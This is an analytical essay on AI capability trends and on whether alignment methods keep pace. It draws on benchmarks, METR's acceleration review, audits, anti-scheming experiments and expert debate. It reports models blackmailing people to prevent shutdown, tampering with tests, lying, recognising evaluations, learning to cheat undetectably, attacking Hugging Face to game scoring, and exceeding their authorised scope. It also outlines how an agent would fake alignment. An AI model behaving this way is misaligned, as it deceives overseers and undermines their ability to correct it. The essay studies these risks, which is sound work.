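The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, still has room to rise. The best score has grown by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that every five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon has been doubling about every 4.3 months. However, the rule is based on models that METR could still measure, and nobody knows whether it holds for newer ones.

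### Two exhausted benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, became saturated in 14 months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. When it opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

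The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections account for some of the rise, but they can't account for most of it. If errors were as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, more than half of the original problems were sound, and the best model in 2025 failed nearly all of those too.

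ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day with a different harness (the software that passes a model its observations and manages its memory) that used features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare companies, as it explained in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

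These results are evidence against treating any particular failure as a permanent limit of AI, but they exaggerate how fast the set of tasks AI cannot do is shrinking overall. Designers build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and their rise looks dramatic. For the same reason, a low score on next year's benchmark would be poor evidence that progress has stopped.

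### Why success on tests exceeds success at work

Evaluators can grade thousands of attempts automatically only if the task has a clear goal and a checkable answer. Much professional work has neither. A researcher, for example, has to decide which experiment is worth running and may not know for months whether the choice was good. Second Thoughts illustrates the difference with an older example, in which language models had outscored people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

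Reliability is another reason. If a model completes half of all five-hour tasks, someone still has to check which ones it got right. When checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the 80% horizon is a better guide to the model's value, and even 80% reliability is too low for many jobs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed tasks for its own researchers without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

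The results varied greatly by type of work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, agents succeeded at monitoring training runs in 79 per cent of cases, but at writing code for the systems that run finished models in only 25 per cent. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's two latest models. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one said it had supplied important insights.

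Naam uses these data to argue that the famous charts are misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates derived from the Epoch index and METR's data are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

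Some of this gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap of 33 by ten leaves a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. If the horizon on real work grew as quickly as on benchmarks, doubling every four months, even the full gap would delay a given milestone by only about 20 months.

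Naam's more damaging claim is that the real horizon grows more slowly. At 80 per cent success, OpenAI's real horizon lengthened far less between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. It grew faster at lower success rates. In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at that level of reliability the horizon more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, and this could have raised or lowered the figures. Agents' ability to complete long tasks occasionally seems to be improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

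### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems help to build their successors, their capabilities could grow faster than past trends suggest. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research work, up from under 1 per cent in February.

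None of this shows that the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether they are. Four METR researchers worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not test these models. They also saw staff surveys and data on training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews.

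Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

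That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had put the factor at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was higher because it included these newer models, according to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026).

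METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, a subjective estimate that it called very uncertain. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is consistent with METR's, which rules out only training compute.

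Staff who answered informal polls said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight, with good reason. In its own randomised trial in 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them faster by 20 per cent (summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Today's tools are much better, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

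Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement, arguing that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and make the risks worse (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Mother Jones reported doubts about METR's independence, since METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it disclosed that one of the report's co-authors had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

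Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower, but all fall within METR's range. The company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version gave a central estimate slightly under two and said the true value might be higher. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

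The difference still matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Under a law with a similar trigger, a regulator might need to know whether the acceleration factor was above two when the best available evidence allows anything from 1.3 to 3.

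There is less sign of acceleration across the industry. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about a sixth faster than Epoch's figure of 14. Naam argues that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and METR listed an unusually slow early period as a reason its estimate might be too high. Premise 1 doesn't depend on acceleration, though. If the existing trend continued at a constant rate and carried over to real work, AI would still overtake people, but later.

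### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Forecasters often mean different events when they give a date. According to Mother Jones, Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, said in the autumn of 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, now seemed likely in 2027. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. In February, Kwa published a simple model on METR's website that predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032.

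The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, expected it in 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would postpone the date.

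Both medians also assume that this happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it had happened by then. Halving that gives a probability of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. The institute surveyed the experts in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Even these forecasters think AI will probably surpass most professionals this century, so they disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how much time remains to solve alignment.

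### What a stall would look like

Evidence that AI had stalled short of human level would have to come from tasks that stay the same while the models change. If OpenAI gave each new model a fixed sample of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks, and success stayed near 35 per cent for several generations despite growing spending, that would be strong evidence. It would also be strong evidence if benchmark scores rose for a long period while agents remained poor at particular kinds of work and people still supplied the important ideas. In that case, AI would have surpassed people on tasks that evaluators can grade but fallen short of them on many others.

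METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. If growth in the company's index fell back to its old rate by late 2027 while its staff used AI more than ever, the recent acceleration would look temporary. The closest to a stall so far is Naam's 80 per cent series from OpenAI, which grew from June to October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations.

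## Is alignment research falling behind?

Premise 2 is that methods for aligning AI, and for checking whether it is aligned, advance more slowly than AI's capabilities. In 2025, models became much more capable but also misbehaved less in their developers' tests, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this claim. But the argument against the frontier bills concerns systems whose work people can no longer check. Researchers who consider today's models fairly well aligned disagree about whether the same methods will work on those systems.

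### What counts as progress

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, measures AI capability with freelance jobs that take about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said that the share of these jobs AI systems did acceptably had risen in a year from less than 2 per cent to about 40 per cent. But nobody can test the alignment of a system that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can test existing models in situations they have thought of, and then have to argue that the results will hold for other models and situations.

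"Progress" in alignment can refer to how well current models behave, how well researchers understand why they behave that way, or whether researchers' methods will still work on stronger models. Behaviour is the easiest to improve. A developer can use examples of good behaviour to train a model out of a bad behaviour without learning what inside the model caused it. Understanding is much less advanced. In an August talk, *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) presented preliminary work on explaining the behaviour of simple computational systems and argued that explaining complex behaviour in neural networks would be a major advance in alignment.

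Alignment also has to meet a rising standard. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models had become better aligned as they became more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. He listed dishonesty, weak resistance to attackers and *reward hacking* (cheating to get a high score) among the unsolved problems. His graphs plot intuitions rather than data, but simple arithmetic supports the point. If researchers cut a model's rate of misbehavior by a factor of 30 and companies then give it 100 times as many tasks, the number of incidents more than triples.

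### Misalignment scores in 2025

Much of the evidence of progress comes from *automated auditing*. Researchers give an AI model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and a separate model judges the transcript. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, a head of alignment research at Anthropic, describes automated auditing as very imperfect but the best available measure.

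Leike had been nervous in early 2025 because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and some early models from this period behaved alarmingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with the tests for its own code, and OpenAI's o3 lied often. Most of these models would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, though Anthropic removed most of this behavior before release.

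The scores then improved with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, which was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Leike rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 equal to Opus 4.5 and wrote that Google's models had improved too. The clearest change was in *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working on its own takes harmful action, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its goals. Anthropic added training material aimed at this behaviour, and the rate fell to almost zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

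Anthropic publishes audit results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, so the company reporting the improvement also trained the models and ran the tests. Leike adds that Anthropic uses the audits to guide its work on reducing misalignment. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the scores as evidence, much as exam results are less informative when teachers prepare pupils for the exact questions. A blackmail rate near zero is good evidence that Anthropic can remove a behaviour it knows about, but weak evidence about behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

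Models might also score better because they recognise the test. Anthropic used measurements of its models' internal workings to estimate this effect. While developing Opus 4.5, it found and removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests, and the final model was less likely to recognise them and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that recognising tests played a fairly minor part in the improvement, though he couldn't vouch for other companies' models.

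### The anti-scheming experiment

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a more controlled experiment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). *Scheming* means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Because this is hard to observe directly, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

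Researchers wrote a set of principles against covert action and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about these principles before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations in more than 180 environments that differed greatly from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell about 30-fold, from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, so the training evidently generalised beyond its examples.

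But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, and they couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. Further adversarial testing still found misbehaviour, and the experiment didn't address a model that already has its own goals and deliberately games its training. It also tested only whether good behaviour carried over to new situations in the same model, while premise 2 depends on whether it carries over to a stronger model.

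### Hubinger's argument that the hard part is still to come

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in late 2025 from an internal document. He is still very worried because he thinks researchers have succeeded under conditions that won't last.

Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the evidence so far does little to rule this out.

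One reason alignment research could fall behind is oversight. Like MIRI, Hubinger expects trouble once people can no longer follow a model's work, because they then can't tell whether a change to the training has helped. In late 2025 he thought nobody had really faced this problem yet, since people could still understand the long records models produced.

By March 2026, Barak thought models had arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could keep them safe. He considered it very good news that alignment was still improving, which he thought was happening because models showed little scheming or collusion, so developers could use them to monitor one another. If models did become schemers, he warned, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment. Hubinger and Barak may mean slightly different things by supervision, since a person can understand one transcript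 without being able to read a million.

Hubinger's other reason is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons and then behave badly where nobody can check. He considers three ways training could cause this, and in early 2024 he estimated how likely each was to become a catastrophic problem.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
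| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most concerning, and developers have done little of this training |

The second row depends on the idea that a pre-trained model can play many characters, and that reinforcement learning reinforces the ones that score well. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so training selects against that character, but training may select for it in a stronger model that imitates it better. Hubinger thinks today's misaligned models often resemble AI villains from fiction, with crude blackmail and openly stated bad intentions. He expects more capable models to play characters that hide their intentions better.

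His argument about long tasks has four steps.

1. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train models for jobs such as running a company. Such jobs reward gaining resources and influence.
2. Enough of this training produces an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most agents with long-term goals have a reason to pretend to be aligned, because the pretence stops developers from changing those goals.
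4. Once an agent pretends successfully, training that rewards only results no longer corrects its goals.

Hubinger puts the chance that any one of his scenarios leads to catastrophe below 50 per cent. He also thinks current investment in alignment is working for current models, so his version of premise 2 is a forecast that existing methods will stop working. The improving scores of 2025 can't refute that forecast.

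### Christiano on training for high scores

Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so he is harder to dismiss as a habitual pessimist. In September he announced that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

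He gave three Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI. He opened the first by describing an "escalating conflict" between people and the AI systems they build, and called the available fixes "promising but partial". Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarised how the conflict arises: training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

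A penalty can have this effect because it falls only on the cheating that developers detect. Suppose cheating raises a model's score by g, developers detect it with probability q, and the penalty is c. The average gain from cheating is:

g − q × c

If cheating gains the model 1 point (g = 1), the penalty for being caught is 5 points (c = 5), and developers catch half of all cheating (q = 0.5), the average gain is 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, so training discourages cheating. If the model happens on a subtler method that developers catch only one time in ten, the average gain becomes 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and training reinforces that method. The model can therefore avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by cheating in ways that are harder to catch, and the developers' scores look equally good in both cases. A larger penalty helps, but no penalty, however large, deters cheating that nobody can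 detect.

Christiano's main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security cheated to get good marks, tampering with records and attacking Hugging Face's platform. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. According to Wiblin, the attack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

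The attack exposed a weakness in the favourable scores of 2025. Most alignment tests examine a model alone in a conversation or a short scenario, but in this case about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another. Barak had written four months earlier that alignment research needed to extend to systems of very many agents. The attack doesn't show that models had become less aligned since 2025, because agents also had more to do and more ability to do damage. Testing that would require comparing the rate of such behaviour under the same conditions in both years.

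Paul Christiano thinks better grading and fixes for reward hacking will work for the next few generations of models, according to the summary accompanying Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, which leaves open the possibility that several could work in combination. He told reporters in October that RLHF was "extremely difficult to scale" and would probably break down at some point, as BetaKit reported in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. His centre is developing a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail, and he put its chance of success closer to 10 than to 50 per cent.

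His estimates of the overall danger are less informative. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. In the November interview he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1. He says these numbers are subjective opinion and that no quantitative model supports them.

One proposed fix is to reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer itself. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, an article by Booth in TIME, describes a method that the company Goodfire presented on 5 November. Goodfire gave models a series of maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then added a *probe*, a small program that detects patterns inside a model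 associated with a concept such as cheating, and used its signal in the training. The company says this sharply reduced cheating. So far it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. It expects the signals to be clearer in larger models but has not tested this at frontier scale.

### Leike's case that alignment is tractable

Leike agrees that researchers have been working "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. He calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. But in January 2026 he was more optimistic than ever, largely because of how developers had dealt with models' bad behaviour in early 2025.

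Many researchers had feared that reinforcement learning would make models deceptive and intent on their own goals, and that developers couldn't correct them. The first signs seemed to confirm this, and Leike described his worries in an internal memo. Within months, simple changes to the training data had removed much of the problem, and he concluded that the memo had aged badly. Misalignment fell even as developers kept expanding reinforcement learning. If such training inevitably caused misalignment, it should have risen.

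Leike also thinks researchers set themselves too hard a target when they try to align a superintelligence directly. In his view, they need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They are well placed to check such a model because its work is in their own field. Whether AI systems could finish the research in time is a separate question. Leike's plan bears on premise 2 because it would leave present methods a much smaller gap to close. He expects current models to develop into such a researcher gradually, so developers could adapt their safeguards along the way.

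He adds that researchers can now measure progress in several parts of the field. They can test how well a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, and how well safeguards withstand a model trying to evade them. These measurements let them discard bad ideas faster than they could when alignment research was mostly theoretical.

Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard and have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Much of the work that would matter with a superintelligence involves such tasks. He suggests ways around the problem, such as having models repeat their most interesting experiments many times. Barak is less hopeful about handing alignment research to AI. He thinks alignment needs many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and that companies will meanwhile use models for increasingly consequential work.

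Both Leike and Barak wrote before the Hugging Face attack. Leike noted that the expansion of reinforcement learning was far from finished, and later models have been a harder test of his view. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is evidence that misalignment returned in a new form, but OpenAI may still be able to correct it, as Anthropic corrected the blackmail.

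Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends strongly on how hard people try to reduce it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk to 7 per cent. If he is right, slow progress in alignment is partly a result of decisions about money and staff, which a law could influence.

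### Does good behaviour carry over to stronger models?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment can carry over from each model to the next. He argues that an aligned model can help people supervise a new one that is only slightly more capable. The new model is weaker than its supervisor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and preserve them. It then helps supervise its successor. Garriga-Alonso compares this to mathematical induction, in which one proves a first case and then proves that each case leads to the next. He thinks Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, establishes the first case.

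Hubinger agrees that this is the main plan and thinks it has a reasonable chance. He objects that capability grows exponentially, so the gap between each model and its successor keeps widening. Another commenter, who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, replied that whether the gap widens depends on the unit of measurement. The index rises by about the same number of points each year. Time horizons grow exponentially in hours, but each doubling may be equally difficult. Suppose a two-hour task divides into two one-hour parts. A model with a one-hour horizon completes each part half the time, so it completes both about a quarter of the time, while a model with a two-hour horizon completes the whole task half the time. The improvement would also be from 25 to 50 per cent for a two-month task and models with horizons of one and two months.

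Hubinger answered that not every task divides so neatly, and that supervising a more capable system may be one that doesn't. This seems right, and it means we can't tell from hours or index points alone whether alignment research is falling behind. The measure that matters is how much of a stronger model's misbehaviour a weaker supervisor catches. As capability rises steadily, that figure could stay the same for years and then drop suddenly.

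Errors may also accumulate from one model to the next. If each handover independently had a 95 per cent chance of working, ten in a row would all work only about 60 per cent of the time. Garriga-Alonso would reply that a failed handover needn't be fatal. He argues that new models are expensive and improve smoothly, so no single one will gain a decisive advantage, and developers can learn from a failure as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. Hubinger fears a less visible failure, in which a misaligned model that helps to design its successor aligns the successor to itself instead of to people. The first model wouldn't need to be able to take over, since it could leave that to a more capable one.

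Some *sandwiching* experiments have tested this kind of supervision directly. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do about a subject, and experts check the outcome. Garriga-Alonso cites a study in which weak human supervisors with AI assistance successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model. Another commenter doubted that this would extend to superhuman systems. People and current AI systems gain by working together because they have different strengths, but people may have little to add once AI is better at everything. A model's training text also contains many examples of experts giving correct answers, but none of a superhuman expert doing so.

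They also disagree about the third step of Hubinger's argument, that most agents with long-term goals would pretend to be aligned. Garriga-Alonso thinks this is true of most mathematically possible agents but not of the ones developers build. He says those are first trained on human writing and take on human attitudes, including a willingness to accept correction. Hubinger replies that training on long tasks will reward the pursuit of power even if the model starts out kind. By late 2025, too little of this training had taken place for either of them to point to a clear result.

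MIRI's Yudkowsky rejects even the first case of the induction. Hubinger had written that he would probably trust the values of Claude 3 Opus, suitably developed, over those of a median human. Yudkowsky replied that Anthropic had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to such a model. He thinks training has taught the model to play a pleasant character without giving it human values. If he is right, good behaviour in weaker models predicts almost nothing about stronger ones. Existing tests can't distinguish his view from Garriga-Alonso's, because he would expect the same good behaviour under either.

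The history of 2025 supports only part of the case for continuity. Someone extrapolating from the polite chatbots of 2023 and 2024 would not have predicted that models trained with more reinforcement learning would tamper with tests and lie. Developers discovered the problem and then corrected it. This is fairly good evidence that they can fix a failure they have seen, but poor evidence that they can predict the next one. The same approach will work on stronger models as long as the failures remain visible and people can recover from them. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. People would then have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems that may be able to hide what they are doing.

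### How to measure the gap

Falling rates of misbehaviour can't show whether alignment is catching up, because a model that hides its faults better also scores better. A useful measurement needs cases in which somebody knows the right answer and the supervisor doesn't. One such measure is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which researchers use when a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

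If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent (W), the strong model scores 75 after training on the supervisor's answers (S), and it scores 80 after training on correct answers (C), then it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between W and C, a PGR of 75 per cent. Researchers could repeat this for each generation of models, keeping the supervisor the same number of time-horizon doublings behind. A steady or rising PGR would support Garriga-Alonso's view, and a falling one would support Hubinger's. But calculating C requires correct answers, so the method works only on tasks that somebody can still check, and it measures a model's skill at a task rather than its intentions.

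Blind audits come closer to testing for hidden intentions. One team trains some copies of a model to pursue a secret goal and leaves others alone, and a second team has to identify the copies with the goal. Anthropic tried a version of this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), and three of four teams found the goal. If an independent body repeated the exercise with each new frontier model, it could record the longest time horizon at which auditors find, say, 95 per cent of planted goals with few false alarms. That figure would roughly approximate the assurance level, and headroom would shrink if the figure doubled more slowly than the time horizon of the best models. The figure would tend to be too high, because a planted goal is probably easier to find than one that a model developed itself and is trying to protect. Shrinking headroom would therefore be strong evidence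 that alignment research was falling behind, while growing headroom would be weaker evidence that it was catching up.

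## What can tests show about a system more capable than its testers?

In a blind audit, somebody already knows which models have a hidden goal, but nobody knows whether a new model has one when its developer tests it before release. The testers have to infer from a limited number of trials how the model will behave in situations they haven't thought of. The frontier bills rely on this inference, which weakens as models become more capable than their testers.

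### Lower and upper bounds

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, so the test gives a *lower bound* on its capability. An *upper bound* would be evidence that the model can do no more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two MIRI researchers, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that observing a model's behaviour can't provide an upper bound. When a model fails a task, testers have no principled way to tell whether it lacks the ability or they haven't found the right instructions, training or tools to bring the ability out.

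OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is an example, though now mainly of historical interest. One benchmark asked models to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of them. In Project Naptime, researchers gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. The first result was correct as a lower bound, but a regulator who read it as the model's limit would have underestimated the model by a factor of 20.

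Better tools still make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's capability evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, because more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities the testers didn't see.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI has a multiple-choice test of the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and it treats a score of 80 per cent as a warning sign. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. This is a sensible precaution against mistaking a refusal for an inability to answer, but it doesn't help detect abilities that nobody knew how to elicit.

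Upper bounds matter because developers often want to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists inability as one of two ways to build a safety case against misalignment. The other is control, meaning safeguards would contain the model even if it were misaligned. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, the argument from inability is never fully secure, and it becomes less plausible with every generation of models.

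### Why misuse is easier to test than misalignment

To assess misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from a model, not to know everything it could do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if somebody steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Testers can probably outdo an amateur but perhaps not a large country's intelligence service. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of this standard, though testers could meet it in principle.

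To assess misalignment, testers have to match the model's own skill at using its abilities, because a misaligned model acting on its own might use some that no human has managed to elicit. Testers also need to know what the model would do, and Barnett and Thiergart say the field lacks even a theoretical approach to measuring that. The closest available test is a *honeypot*, a staged opportunity to do harm without apparent risk of being caught. A model that takes the opportunity is misaligned, but one that declines may either be aligned or have recognised the trap.

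Many safety plans assume that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. The developer tests for a weaker version of the ability and plans to add safeguards before the full version arrives. This fails if the interval between the two is shorter than the developer expected. At the growth rate in the headroom illustration, capability would almost triple between tests held six months apart. The plan also fails if a single improvement produces the warning sign and the dangerous ability together. A thorough test before release might still catch the ability in time to prevent misuse, but a misaligned model could do harm earlier, during training or internal use.

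Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can mark the latest point by which somebody must act, but can't show that waiting until then is safe. They want developers to commit to stopping at red lines set much lower than reliable tests would require, and outside auditors to have the same access to models that developers have. They also ask lawmakers to state the limits of evaluations and to require other safety measures. They admit that they have no adequate substitute for evaluations.

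### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose that the tests resemble real use perfectly and that the model makes no attempt to hide anything. Testers run a model n times and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record, statisticians set the probability equal to 5 per cent:

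(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

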